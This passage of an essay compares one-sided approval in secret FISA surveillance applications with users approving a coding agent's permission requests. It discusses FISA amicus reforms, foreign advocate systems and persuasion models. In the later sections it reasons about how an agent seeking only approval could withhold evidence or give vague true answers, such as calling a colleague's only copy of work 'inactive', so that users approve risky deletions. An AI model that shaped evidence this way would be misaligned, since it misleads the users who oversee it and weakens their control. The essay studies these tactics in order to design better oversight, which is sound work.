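- It left out the required statement about the reliability of one of two informants.

The department said that none of the 209 errors affected a finding of probable cause. The FBI stressed that many were misspellings or slightly wrong dates, and that the applications predated the more than 40 reforms it had ordered after the Page review. In the first 14 applications, the FBI had found 64 errors among about 2,651 factual statements, or about 2.4%.

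The Inspector General thought this response showed too much tolerance for error. More than half of the errors that the department called non-material were not misspellings or wrong dates. In one, the FBI told the court that a target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, when the document showed a return from another continent. The department may have had good reasons to consider this harmless, but it was judging its own applications, and no one representing the targets helped decide which errors mattered.

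The audit also could not show how common failures like those in the Page applications are. The auditors did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, so an omission was found only if the documents they or the FBI's lawyers checked happened to reveal it. Most of the serious problems in the Page applications were omissions, which the Inspector General found by searching the whole investigation. The auditors also did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the three that contained material errors don't give a reliable rate for the other 3,370 or so from those years. The department has since begun to check a sample of applications for missing facts.

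### Errors of judgment and errors in the file

An approver can let a bad request through because of an error of judgment or an error in the file. In the first case, the defect is visible in the file, but the approver overlooks it or reasons badly about it, as Utah's judges did when they approved warrants with obvious gaps. In the second, the request looks sound because the file contains something false or leaves something out. The judges who approved surveillance of Page may have reasoned well from what they had.

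The difference limits what careful reading can achieve. Suppose that a share *s* of bad requests look bad on paper, and that the approver refuses a share *j* of these. If the approver allows all the bad requests that look sound, then the catch rate is

*c* = *s* × *j*

In an invented example, half of all bad requests look bad on paper and the approver refuses 60% of those (*j*), so the catch rate *c* is 30%. More time, better training or an opponent who reads the same file can raise *j*, but even at *j* = 100%, the catch rate is only 50%. It can go higher only if someone adds new information to the file.

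An opponent might do this by asking questions. The table lists some of the errors in the Page applications and what a capable lawyer could have asked about them after reading only the application.

| Error | Possible question | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of Page's work with another US agency | Did he have an innocent reason to meet Russian officers? | A memorandum from that agency |
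| Exaggeration of Steele's record | Which criminal proceedings used his reports? | The agent who had handled him |
| No mention that a key source was a "boaster" | How reliable are Steele's own sources? | The FBI's interview with Steele |
| False basis for the claim about Steele and the press | Has anyone asked him? | Steele, and a document in the supporting file |
| No mention of Page's denials to an informant | What else did he say in that conversation? | The recording |
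| No mention of a campaign colleague's denials to an informant | None, because the application did not refer to that conversation | Another recording |
| "Truthful and cooperative" source in the renewals | What did this person tell you? | The record of the interview |

So an opponent could have raised a useful question about most of these errors, but could not have proved any of them from the application. The list was also drawn up with hindsight, and a lawyer who did not know the answers might have spent the time on other questions, as the court's adviser did. When government lawyers did ask about the other agency and the news article, they received false assurances and accepted them.

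The four material errors in the audit divide more evenly by whether spotting them required the underlying documents. A checklist would have been enough to catch the missing statement about an informant, and an opponent could have asked how recent the evidence about the financial account was. But the remarks meant to provoke the police and the confusion between a group and a cause would not have stood out without those documents.

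An opponent would have been more effective with the power to demand documents instead of assurances. They could have found Page's denial and the false basis for the claim about the press in the supporting file alone. The memorandum about his work for the other agency was elsewhere in the FBI's records. Page could quickly have told a lawyer about that work, but nobody, including an outside lawyer the court appoints as an adviser, can consult the target of secret surveillance.

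Access is usually easier to arrange for a coding agent's requests. A counter-party that sees only the agent's request can ask who owns the branches the agent wants to delete, but it depends on the agent's answer, much as the lawyers depended on the FBI's answers. If it can read the repository, it can check who last worked on each branch and whether the work exists elsewhere.

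## Reforms that gave the absent side a lawyer

A court that normally hears one side can bring in a lawyer for the other side in every application, or only when a judge thinks a question is hard. The FISA court does it selectively. Queensland, Victoria, Sweden and Denmark have a lawyer take part in every application for certain kinds of secret surveillance, except in some emergencies. Bringing in a lawyer selectively takes less work, but someone first has to recognise which requests need one, and in the FISA court that is a judge who has heard only the government.

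### Robertson and Bates

In 2013, leaks by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, drew public attention to the FISA court. That July, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, held a public workshop. James Robertson, a retired federal judge who had served on the court, said there that "a judge needs to hear both sides of a case", according to CBS News' *Former judge admits flaws with secret FISA court*. He suggested that a civil liberties group or the board itself could argue against the government's requests to the court, according to The Hill's *Former judge calls for FISA court improvements*. He denied that the court was a rubber stamp.

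Robertson said that one-sided approval "works just fine" for individual warrants, according to a press report copied in Infowarrior's *Former FISA judge*. He was mainly worried about Section 702, which Congress added to the law in 2008. Under Section 702, the government submits a certification, usually once a year, with rules on whom the agencies may target and how they may keep, share and search what they collect. If the court approves the rules, the agencies choose the targets themselves, without showing the court probable cause against each one. The targets must be foreigners outside the United States, but the agencies also collect the messages that Americans exchange with them. Robertson thought that approving such rules amounted to making policy, and that this was not a judge's job.

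John Bates, a former presiding judge of the court, opposed a standing advocate in his January 2014 submission to Congress, *Comments of the Judiciary on Proposals Regarding the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (Bates, 2014). He argued that most applications depend on facts about one target, and that an advocate who could neither speak to the target nor investigate would be little help with those facts. He also warned about the extra work and about giving surveillance suspects more procedural protections than other suspects have, according to HuffPost's *Surveillance Judge Complains NSA Reforms Will Increase Courts' Workload*. But he accepted that an outside lawyer could help when the court asked for one.

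Bates wrote again in August 2014, to Senator Patrick Leahy, about a bill to create special advocates. Government lawyers have a heightened duty of candour when they are the only side present, and Bates warned that officials who faced an adversary might become reluctant to tell the court everything (quoted in emptywheel's *A Better Reform than USA Freedom*, 2014). Lawfare's *Judge Bates and a FISA "Special Advocate"* points out that Bates spoke only for certain judges who had served on the two surveillance courts in his January comments.

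His point about facts is the strongest. In the Carter Page case, an opposing lawyer who had only the application could have asked good questions but proved almost nothing. The comparison with ordinary suspects is weaker, because people usually find out when the police search their homes, while most targets of secret surveillance never learn of it and so cannot challenge it later.

The workload would be manageable for the advocates. The court received 352 applications in 2024. If a lawyer spent a full eight-hour day on each, that would come to 2,816 hours a year, or less than two full-time jobs. But the judges and the government's lawyers would also have to answer the objections, and Bates's concerns included the court's own time.

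The argument about candour is hard to test. In the Page case, officials left out important facts even though no adversary was present, so a one-sided hearing does not guarantee full disclosure. But they might have disclosed even less had an opponent been there.

Robertson and Bates agreed on more than their public positions suggest. Both thought an opposing advocate was least needed for individual warrants, but the flawed Page applications were for individual warrants.

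### Powers of an amicus

Congress chose something close to what Bates had said he could accept. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the court keeps a list of people who can serve as amicus curiae, an outside lawyer or expert who advises the court and represents no client. The list must have at least five names, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*. The court must appoint someone from it when the court itself thinks that an application involves a new or important question of how to read the law, but it can decline if it formally finds that an appointment would be inappropriate. It may also appoint an amicus in any other case.

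The judge therefore decides whether anyone will challenge the government. The test concerns law, so an application that relies on false facts does not meet it if the legal rule is familiar. Whether an amicus opposes the government depends on the case and the person. An amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties, explain a technology to the judge, or conclude that the government is right.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 also required the court to appoint an amicus for every Section 702 submission unless it found that this was inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The court then had at most 60 days to rule, except in extraordinary circumstances. But the act also restricted the issues that amici may address and favoured former government staff in their selection, as Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress. Amici thus took part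 more often but had less freedom to raise a problem that the judge had not noticed.

An amicus can see the application and other materials that the court considers relevant, subject to the rules on classified information. In June 2026 a coalition of civil society groups complained that amici still could not get everything they needed and that the court left them out of too many important cases. Their letter, EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), supported three bills that would strengthen the role. The bills' amicus provisions come from an amendment that the Senate passed 77 to 19 in 2020 but that never became law.

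An amicus also cannot appeal. The government can appeal a refused application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review. If the court approves an application, it can refer a legal question to the Court of Review, but the amicus cannot force it to. A wrongful refusal is therefore easier to correct than a wrongful approval.

### Seven appointments in 2024

The two surveillance courts made seven amicus appointments in 2024, involving five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. At least two of the seven were for Section 702 certifications, because court orders appointed amici for such submissions in July and December. The 352 applications reported that year exclude those certifications, so at most five applications, or 1.4%, involved an amicus. The share could be lower, because the Administrative Office counts each person separately even when several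 work on the same matter.

In 2024, the court never found that appointing an amicus would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The government also did not drop or rewrite any proposed application after the court said it was considering an amicus for a new legal question. So there were few appointments because the judges thought few applications raised such a question.

The record includes at least one more order appointing amici, on 21 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice did not report the number of amici in its letter to Congress about that year.

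The court appoints the same lawyers repeatedly. Amy Jeffress served in 2018 and 2024, and David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, served in 2020 and 2024. Their experience helps because most earlier decisions in the field are secret. But reappointing them means that a handful of lawyers, whom the court selects, supply most of the opposition it hears.

### The FBI's searches of collected data

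The best-documented case concerns the FBI's use of messages collected under Section 702. An agent can search them for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. In 2018 Congress required the agencies to record each search term that refers to a US person, broadly an American citizen, permanent resident, company or association.

The government submitted rules under which the FBI would record every search term but not mark which ones referred to US persons. The FISA court thought the submission raised new legal questions and appointed three amici. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*, the amici raised several concerns at a hearing in July 2018, and the FISA court told the government that it shared some of them. In September the government submitted revised rules that required an FBI lawyer's approval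 before agents read the results of certain searches that covered many people under one justification.

In October, Judge James Boasberg ruled that this was not enough and that the FBI had to record which terms referred to US persons. He also held that the FBI's rules for searching and handling the data violated the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. He thought the rules were acceptable as written, but ruled against them because the FBI had not followed similar ones properly in the past. He suggested adopting the amici's proposal that agents write down why they expected a search about a US person to meet the legal standard.

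The government appealed instead. In 2019 the Court of Review upheld the ruling on records. It did not decide whether the rules violated the Fourth Amendment, because the FBI had to rewrite them anyway.

The amici clearly influenced the remedy, since Boasberg credits them with it in his opinion. Their effect on the finding of a violation is less certain, because he also had evidence of the FBI's past conduct and might have reached the same result without them.

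The FBI later began requiring written reasons in stages, according to PCLOB's 2026 report on Section 702. From 2021, agents had to write a justification before reading the results of a search about a US person. From September 2023, they had to write it before searching, and Congress put this into law in 2024. The report has less authority than the board's earlier ones because staff issued it when the board lacked the three members needed for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

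| Year | US-person terms the FBI searched for |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

We can't tell how much of this fall is due to the amici, because the FBI also changed its software so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data. It also required approval from a supervisor or lawyer and introduced penalties for careless searches. PCLOB's staff think that written reasons probably helped, but nobody has separated the effects.

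Some of the missing searches may have been justified. Officials told PCLOB that the long form, repeated audits and fear of discipline could discourage agents from making legitimate searches, and that some agents may be reading messages by hand instead. This is like wrongly refusing a permission request, except that the refusal never appears in the statistics because the requester gives up before asking.

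Since 2014, the FBI had also used a filter that let agents pick out one participant's messages from the results of a search. Justice Department staff questioned it during a field office review in August 2024, and in February 2025 the department decided that each use was a new search that needed its own record and, for a US person, its own justification and approval. EPIC's coalition called the use of the filter systematic evasion of the law. PCLOB's staff considered the privacy risk small, because the filter nearly always showed part of what the agent had already found. Auditors noticed the filter by looking at how agents worked, but an amicus who reads the written rules has little chance of finding a practice they don't mention.

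### Limits on vetting travellers

The NSA searches Section 702 data to check whether foreigners who want to travel to the United States have links to terrorism or, since 2024, to international drug trafficking. The results can include information about Americans.

In July 2024 the court appointed amici to address whether the NSA's revised vetting rules complied with the surveillance law and the Fourth Amendment, and whether a new ban on FBI searches purely for evidence of crime also covered data from older certifications. In September the court approved the rules on both points, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (*ODNI Releases September 2024 FISC Opinion on FISA 702 Certification Amendments*, 2025).

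The amici had more effect a few months later, when the government proposed a new certification for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking. They warned that the certification would make much more information about Americans available through vetting. The court discussed this concern in its opinion, and the government responded by further restricting what the NSA could pass on. PCLOB's staff cite this as an example of the amici's influence, and the sequence of events supports them.

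One commentator wondered whether the limits went too far. The NSA can generally pass on an American's details only if they appear to contain significant foreign intelligence and are necessary to protect against terrorism or certain drug threats. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* gives the example of a traveller with ties to an American drug smuggler. If the smuggler's name has no significant intelligence value, should the NSA withhold it from border officials? An opponent can make an approver too strict as well as more careful, and outsiders can seldom tell which has happened in a secret programme.

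### An application refused, and one granted

In January 2025 the court denied an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique. It found that the government had not shown, as required, probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, each of the "facilities or places" the government wanted to monitor. The court had appointed an amicus because the application raised new questions of law, according to *ODNI Releases January 2025 FISC Opinion on FISA Title I* (ODNI, 2025).

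ODNI's account does not describe what the amicus argued, and the judge might have refused the application without one. An amicus also doesn't guarantee a refusal. In an earlier case, in March 2020, Judge Rosemary Collyer granted an application that depended on the meaning of the same word, "facilities". She had consulted two amici, Kris and the computer scientist Ben Johnson, who had worked for the NSA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons*.

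Comparing approval rates with and without amici would not show whether amici change outcomes, because the court appoints them for applications that raise unusual legal questions, and those may be more likely to fail anyway. A fair test would assign amici at random among similar applications. No surveillance court appears to have tried this.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Surveillance continued because existing orders remain in force until they expire. The court had approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

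The duty to appoint an amicus for Section 702 submissions is in a part of the law that did not lapse. But it covers only certifications and procedures submitted under Section 702, so it will have nothing to apply to unless Congress restores the section. Once the current orders expire, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, and the court will decide those applications after hearing only the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The 2015 rule on new questions of law would still apply to those applications.

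Congress had not restored Section 702 by early December 2026. Supporters wanted to add its renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to do so (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Civil liberties groups objected to passing it this way, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026). A renewal without changes would bring the 2024 duty back into use, and some of the competing bills would give amici more power.

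### A lawyer for every application

Queensland created its Public Interest Monitor in the late 1990s, and Victoria's began work in 2013. Police who want a warrant for a covert search or a hidden surveillance device must notify the monitor, who can appear before the judge, question the applicant and argue against the warrant. The monitor can do this without a judge first deciding that the case is difficult.

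The monitor is more useful than a lawyer who only comments on a document, because the monitor can question the officer. An officer who has left something out must then either disclose it or give a false answer to a direct question. Queensland's monitor also gathers statistics on how police use the warrants and how effective they are, which provides some of the information that judges in Utah seldom receive.

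Victoria later extended the idea to police informants. A royal commission had investigated how Victoria Police used Nicola Gobbo, a defence barrister, to inform on her own clients. Under a 2023 law, the monitor also examines proposals to register certain high-risk informants. The extension suggests that the state valued the monitor's work, but it does not measure whether warrant decisions had improved.

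Sweden introduced public representatives for secret surveillance cases in 2004. The government appoints experienced lawyers and judges to the role, and one takes part when a prosecutor asks a court to approve surveillance such as a secret wiretap. The court can go ahead without one if a delay would seriously endanger the purpose of the surveillance. Under the Code of Judicial Procedure, the representative can see everything in the case, speak at the hearing and appeal the decision. Either side can therefore ask a higher court to correct a mistake, which avoids the imbalance in the American system.

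In Denmark, the court appoints a lawyer for the person whose communications the police want to intercept. The lawyer can attend the hearings, read the material the police have gathered and comment before the judge decides. But the lawyer may not contact the person without the police's consent.

The Danish lawyer acts for a particular person, while the Swedish representative protects the privacy of individuals in general. When a wiretap also picks up a suspect's family or colleagues, a lawyer for the suspect has less reason than the Swedish representative to raise their privacy, although it may be the best argument for a narrower order.

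| | When the lawyer takes part | What the lawyer can do | Contact with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA court amicus | When the judge sees a new or significant legal question, or chooses to appoint one; by default for Section 702 submissions | Argue the issues that the court sets; no right to appeal | No |
| Monitors in Queensland and Victoria | Applications for specified covert powers | Question the applicant and argue against the warrant | No |
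| Swedish public representative | Specified secret surveillance cases, except when too urgent | See the whole file, speak and appeal | No |
| Danish appointed lawyer | Requests to intercept communications | Attend hearings, read police material and comment | Only if the police agree |

### When approval rates stay high

Swedish courts still refuse very few requests for secret wiretaps. As with search warrants, this does not show that review is ineffective, because prosecutors may drop weak requests before filing them, and a request that the court narrows counts as an approval.

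Recording the opposing lawyer's position as well as the court's decision would help. Take 1,000 applications of which the judge approves 990, with invented figures for the lawyer's objections. If the lawyer opposed 100 and the judge approved 90 of those, the judge usually sides with the police even against a reasoned objection, and someone should read those 90 cases to see who was right. If the lawyer opposed only 10 and the judge refused all 10, the lawyer has a lot of influence but may be objecting too rarely.

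The second pattern could mean that the opponent has become a rubber stamp. A monitor who sees the same officers every week, finds most of their applications sound and never hears from a target has reasons to stop looking hard. An auditor could test for this by planting a bad request, as with an approver, and by checking whether the monitor's questions led to new facts, conditions or withdrawals.

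A researcher could also measure the effect of Victoria's monitor, which began work in 2013, by comparing warrants there before and after that year with warrants in a state that made no such change. The comparison should include withdrawn and narrowed applications, and what the searches found. Sweden's reform is harder to evaluate because it applied to the whole country at once.

### Advocates who cannot ask their client

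The United Kingdom uses special advocates in some court cases that involve secret evidence, such as appeals against deportation on national security grounds. These cases have two sides from the start, and the person affected knows about the case. A special advocate sees the secret evidence and can challenge it in closed hearings, but after seeing it generally cannot discuss the case with that person without the court's permission.

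Suppose a secret report places a man at a meeting in Leeds on a certain date. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask him where he was, because the question would reveal the allegation. The advocate can still point out that the report has only one source or contradicts another document. The Page case had a similar problem, because the target himself had some of the missing facts.

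In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could not make up for this unless the person knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A secret wiretap cannot meet that condition, because telling the target would defeat its purpose. A lawyer who opposes one can test the police's reasoning and demand documents, but often cannot give the target's account of the facts.

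### Selective or universal opposition

How well selective opposition works depends on whether the bad requests are the ones that attract an opponent. Let *t* be the share of bad requests that an opponent contests. If the approver catches a share *c*₁ of the contested ones and *c*₀ of the rest, the overall catch rate is

*c* = *t* × *c*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *c*₀

Suppose assigning an opponent to every request doubles the share of bad requests caught from 30% to 60%. If the trigger assigns an opponent to only one bad request in ten, the overall share is 33%, and nearly all of the benefit is lost. A trigger based on new questions of law may do even worse at catching factual errors, because they can occur in the most routine application.

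Universal opposition has this advantage only while the opponents do their work well. If a lawyer has to contest so many requests that *c*₁ falls to 35%, opposing everything achieves little more than the poor trigger and costs much more. An authority can also combine the two designs by opposing all requests of certain risky kinds and a random sample of the rest, so that requesters cannot be sure a routine-looking request will go unchallenged.

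Selective opposition is most efficient when one decision covers many later actions. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports an ODNI estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. No group of lawyers could contest each choice of target, but a few amici could contest the rules that governed all of them. A coding agent's user makes a similar decision, on a much smaller scale, by clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command. An objection at that point could prevent many bad actions rather than just one.

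Software can also apply a trigger without relying on the approver to notice a problem. Before the user sees a request, a program can often detect that the command would delete files or change a shared server, and call in an opponent. It would still miss a harmful command that looks ordinary, so the random sample would remain useful.

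## Theories of one-sided evidence and when an opponent helps

Researchers can't isolate an opponent's effect from court records, but economists have worked out what it should be in theory. Their models have a sender, who controls some of the evidence and wants a particular decision, and a receiver, who makes the decision. In a permission request, the sender is the requester and the receiver is the approver. In most of these models the receiver reasons perfectly and never gets tired, so any mistakes come from the one-sided evidence and not from haste.

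### A prosecutor who never lies

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

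A judge faces 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the investigation reveals who is guilty, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does better with a less precise investigation that has only two possible results, "looks guilty" and "looks innocent". He wants all 30 guilty defendants to look guilty, along with as many innocent ones as possible. But the judge will stop convicting if the innocent outnumber the guilty in that group, so he can add at most 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. He therefore picks an investigation that makes an innocent person look guilty with probability 30/70, or 3/7.

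| | Looks guilty | Looks innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. She understands why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, and she knows that each person she convicts has an even chance of being innocent. The investigation helps only the prosecutor, because the judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

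A duty to disclose doesn't prevent this, because the prosecutor gains by choosing what to look for, even though he reports everything he finds. Real prosecutors can't control their evidence so precisely, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other rules of communication would let a sender do better against a rational receiver, so 60% is the upper limit in this example. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested the one-sender model in a laboratory and found strong support for it. Their senders chose noisy evidence, and the receivers followed it.

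### When the approver would say yes anyway

Suppose that 97% of an agent's requests are safe, and that the user approves anything at least 90% likely to be safe because a bad approval does nine times as much harm as a good approval does good. The user can then rationally approve every request without reading it, which makes them a rubber stamp with a catch rate of zero.

An agent gains nothing by informing a user who already approves every request, because more information could only lead to refusals. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that a sender can't gain from persuasion if the receiver already does what the sender wants. An agent that cared only about approval would therefore have no reason to explain its commands.

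A stricter user who needs 99% confidence won't approve an unexplained request, so the agent has to supply evidence to get any approvals. By the prosecutor's logic, it will supply just enough. Out of 1,000 requests, 970 are safe, and bad requests can make up at most 1% of the approved group. The agent can therefore get about 980 approvals (970 ÷ 0.99), of which about 10 are for bad requests.

| Confidence the user needs | Requests approved | Bad requests let through | Catch rate |
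|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 30 | 0% |
| 97.5% | about 995 | about 25 | 17% |
| 99% | about 980 | about 10 | 67% |
| 99.9% | about 971 | about 1 | 97% |

So an approver can raise the catch rate without an opponent by demanding more proof. But this works only if the agent believes the demand. A user who wants the task finished and would settle for 90% can't credibly demand 98%. The table also holds only if the agent can always prove that a safe request is safe. When it can't, a stricter user will also refuse some safe requests.

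### Adding a rival

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the model to several senders. Half of the 60 people who look guilty are innocent. If the defendants have a lawyer who wants acquittals and can also order any test, the lawyer orders a further test that separates the innocent from the guilty. The judge then convicts only the 30 who are guilty.

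The prosecutor can't prevent this by designing a different investigation. As long as the judge is unsure, the side she leans against gains from another test, so the process stops only when she knows the truth. Competition tends to bring out more information because each side can add to what the other has revealed but can't remove it. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reaches a similar result for any number of senders with opposed interests.

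An opponent helps only if it wants a different outcome. If two senders both want approval, they can reveal just as little as one would. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that their model also allows an outcome in which both senders reveal everything against their own interests, because neither can undo the other's disclosure, but they find this prediction unappealing. A second copy of a coding agent that also wants the task finished is therefore a poor substitute for an opponent.

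Gentzkow and Kamenica say that their main results depend on four strong assumptions, and a coding agent's request meets none of them fully.

| Assumption | Coding agent's request |
|---|---|
| Evidence is free, and each side can run any test | A counter-party that sees only the prompt can't run tests; one that can read the repository can run many, at some cost |
| Each side can base its evidence on the same facts as the other | This also requires access to the repository, and to the user's instructions |
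| No side starts with private knowledge | The agent has usually read files and messages that the counter-party hasn't |
| The receiver can take in any amount of evidence at no cost | Users may have only seconds for each prompt |

The last assumption may matter most. In the model, the worst a sender can do is provide nothing. In practice, either side can bury a useful fact under a page of argument, and a user who gets two long statements instead of one short command may read neither. (The complexity results on AI debate assume a judge with limited computing power instead.)

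Other models give less encouraging results. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* cites two in which competition reduces disclosure, and *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) notes that the effect depends on what information each sender can produce. Wu and Ye also tested two competing senders who revealed evidence publicly, one after the other, and together they revealed more than the single sender had. A request followed by an objection is also sequential, though the experiment's receivers didn't have to get through hundreds of prompts a day.

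### Drawing conclusions from silence

An approver may not need a rival to get the same information. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can hide facts but can't falsify them. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker understands the parties' motives and knows which facts matter.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a branch that holds between zero and three pieces of unfinished work, and the user becomes less willing to approve with each piece. The agent can show the true number or leave it out. If the number is zero, the agent will show it, so a user who sees no number can rule out zero. An agent whose branch holds one piece will then show that too, so that the user doesn't suspect two or three. By the same reasoning, an agent with two pieces will show the number, so a missing number can only mean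 three. A user who assumes the worst whenever the number is missing therefore learns the truth each time.

This depends on several conditions, and an agent's request meets some of them better than a warrant application does. One condition is that the facts can be verified. An officer's account of an informant often can't be, but software can copy the list of branches straight from the repository instead of relying on the agent's summary.

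The requester also has to know the fact. An agent that never checked who owns a branch isn't withholding the answer, so the user can infer little from its silence. The user can deal with this by refusing any deletion unless the agent has checked ownership. An honest but careless agent then has to check, which takes it a moment.

The hardest condition is that the approver has to know what is missing. The FISA court could infer nothing from the FBI's silence about Carter Page's work for another agency, because it had no reason to expect such work. A user who doesn't know that colleagues keep branches on the server won't notice that the prompt omits them. A form with required fields, such as the branch's owner, could supply some of this knowledge, because even a beginner would notice a blank field. But a form can't cover a danger its designer didn't foresee, so an opponent who can investigate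 has the advantage in those cases. Milgrom and Roberts found that the decision-maker needs less knowledge and less scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Without such opposition, competition generally doesn't make up for a lack of both.

Users also have to be sceptical of vague answers. Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, shows that a sender who can only tell the truth may still do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. This can happen when the receiver has two options, the sender always wants the same one, and there are many possible situations. An agent might describe every branch as "inactive for over a month". This could be true of all the safe branches and a few that hold the only copy of a colleague's work, and a user who believes such branches are safe often enough will approve. A user can defeat this strategy by insisting on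 exact facts, but accepting the vague statement is also rational.

Reporting costs cause a different problem because they can keep both sides silent. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, Emons and Fluet (2016) consider two informed parties who want opposite decisions and have to pay to present the truth. Suppose the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, values near the middle are the most common, and reporting costs each side 0.1. If neither side reports, the judge picks 0.5. The side that wants a lower number then reports only when the truth is below 0.4, and the side that wants a higher number reports only when it is above 0.6. Between those values, a report would cost either side more than it could gain, so the judge hears nothing in the most common cases.

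Emons and Fluet show that the judge can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one side. If she hears only the side that wants a low number, she reads silence as a sign that the truth is high, which pushes that side to report more often. When the likelihood falls in a straight line from its peak at 0.5 to both ends of the range, she picks 0.8 after silence, and that side stays silent only when the truth is above 0.7. She hears nothing in 18% of cases, compared with 36% when both sides may speak, and her average squared error falls by about a fifth.

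This result applies only loosely to permission requests, because it assumes that the judge chooses from a continuous scale and that both parties know the truth. But it gives a reason to put the burden of proof on the agent before adding an opponent. If a user refuses whatever the agent leaves unexplained, the agent has to report in more cases, and the user still has only one statement to read.

### Paying people to take sides

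In the theories so far, senders could get evidence easily, and the difficulty was making them share it. But someone first has to look for the evidence, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes and extends that model.

An organisation can choose between two opposite decisions and a middle course. For the deletion request, it could approve the request in full, refuse it, or allow deletion of only the copies on the user's machine. Someone has to look for reasons on each side. The organisation can't measure effort or write a contract that pays for good evidence, so it can reward investigators only according to the decision. If an investigator finds a strong reason on each side, the two cancel out and the organisation takes the middle course, as it would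 if the investigator had found nothing.

Suppose each search costs the investigator $1 and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the evidence tips the decision either way. If the investigator searches only one side, they earn the bonus 40% of the time. If they search both, they earn it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be $12.50 to justify its $1 cost. The organisation then pays $6 on average for the two searches.

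Two partisans each search one side, and each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. For each partisan, this happens when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which is 24% of the time. A bonus of about $4.17 covers each partisan's effort, and the organisation pays $2 on average for both. If each search succeeded half the time, a neutral investigator would gain nothing from the second search, so no bonus of this kind would get them to search both sides. Two partisans could still do so for $2 on average.

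The argument depends on good investigation being hard to reward directly. Training can reward an AI model much as a bonus rewards a person, so a reviewer rewarded for changing decisions has the same reason to stop after one search. But a developer can also test a neutral reviewer on requests whose right answers the developer already knows and reward it for accuracy, which makes the case for partisan AI reviewers weaker than the case for partisan lawyers.

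Real advocates can often conceal what they find, although Beniers and colleagues assume that investigators can't. Che and Kartik (2008), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study advisers who share the decision-maker's goals but start with a different opinion. Advisers who disagree more investigate harder but reveal less of what they find. Che and Kartik conclude that the best adviser still disagrees at least somewhat. An opponent who discovers that a colleague's branch is safely backed up has no reason to mention it, so the agent still has to make its own case.

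Having both partisans search at once can also cost the organisation more. If one quickly finds good evidence, the other can no longer win outright and will stop searching unless the organisation also pays for the middle course. But then it sometimes pays people who did nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that it can save money by having one partisan search first and adjusting the second one's reward to what the first has found. Permission requests already follow this order, with the agent making its case first. The opponent should therefore be rewarded for getting a dangerous request narrowed as well as for getting it refused. The drawback is a slower decision or less searching.

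In a related model, *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that the first speaker's report can set the burden of proof for the second. With the right burden, both report truthfully. An agent that shows who owns each branch and where the backups are would leave its opponent with more to prove than an agent that shows only a command.

An opponent is also unnecessary for requests that would fail anyway. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm prefers its existing product. The production department looks for arguments against a new product only after the sales department has found evidence for it. Likewise, a system could wait to call in an opponent until an agent has made a case that would otherwise win approval.

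### When an opponent is worth its cost

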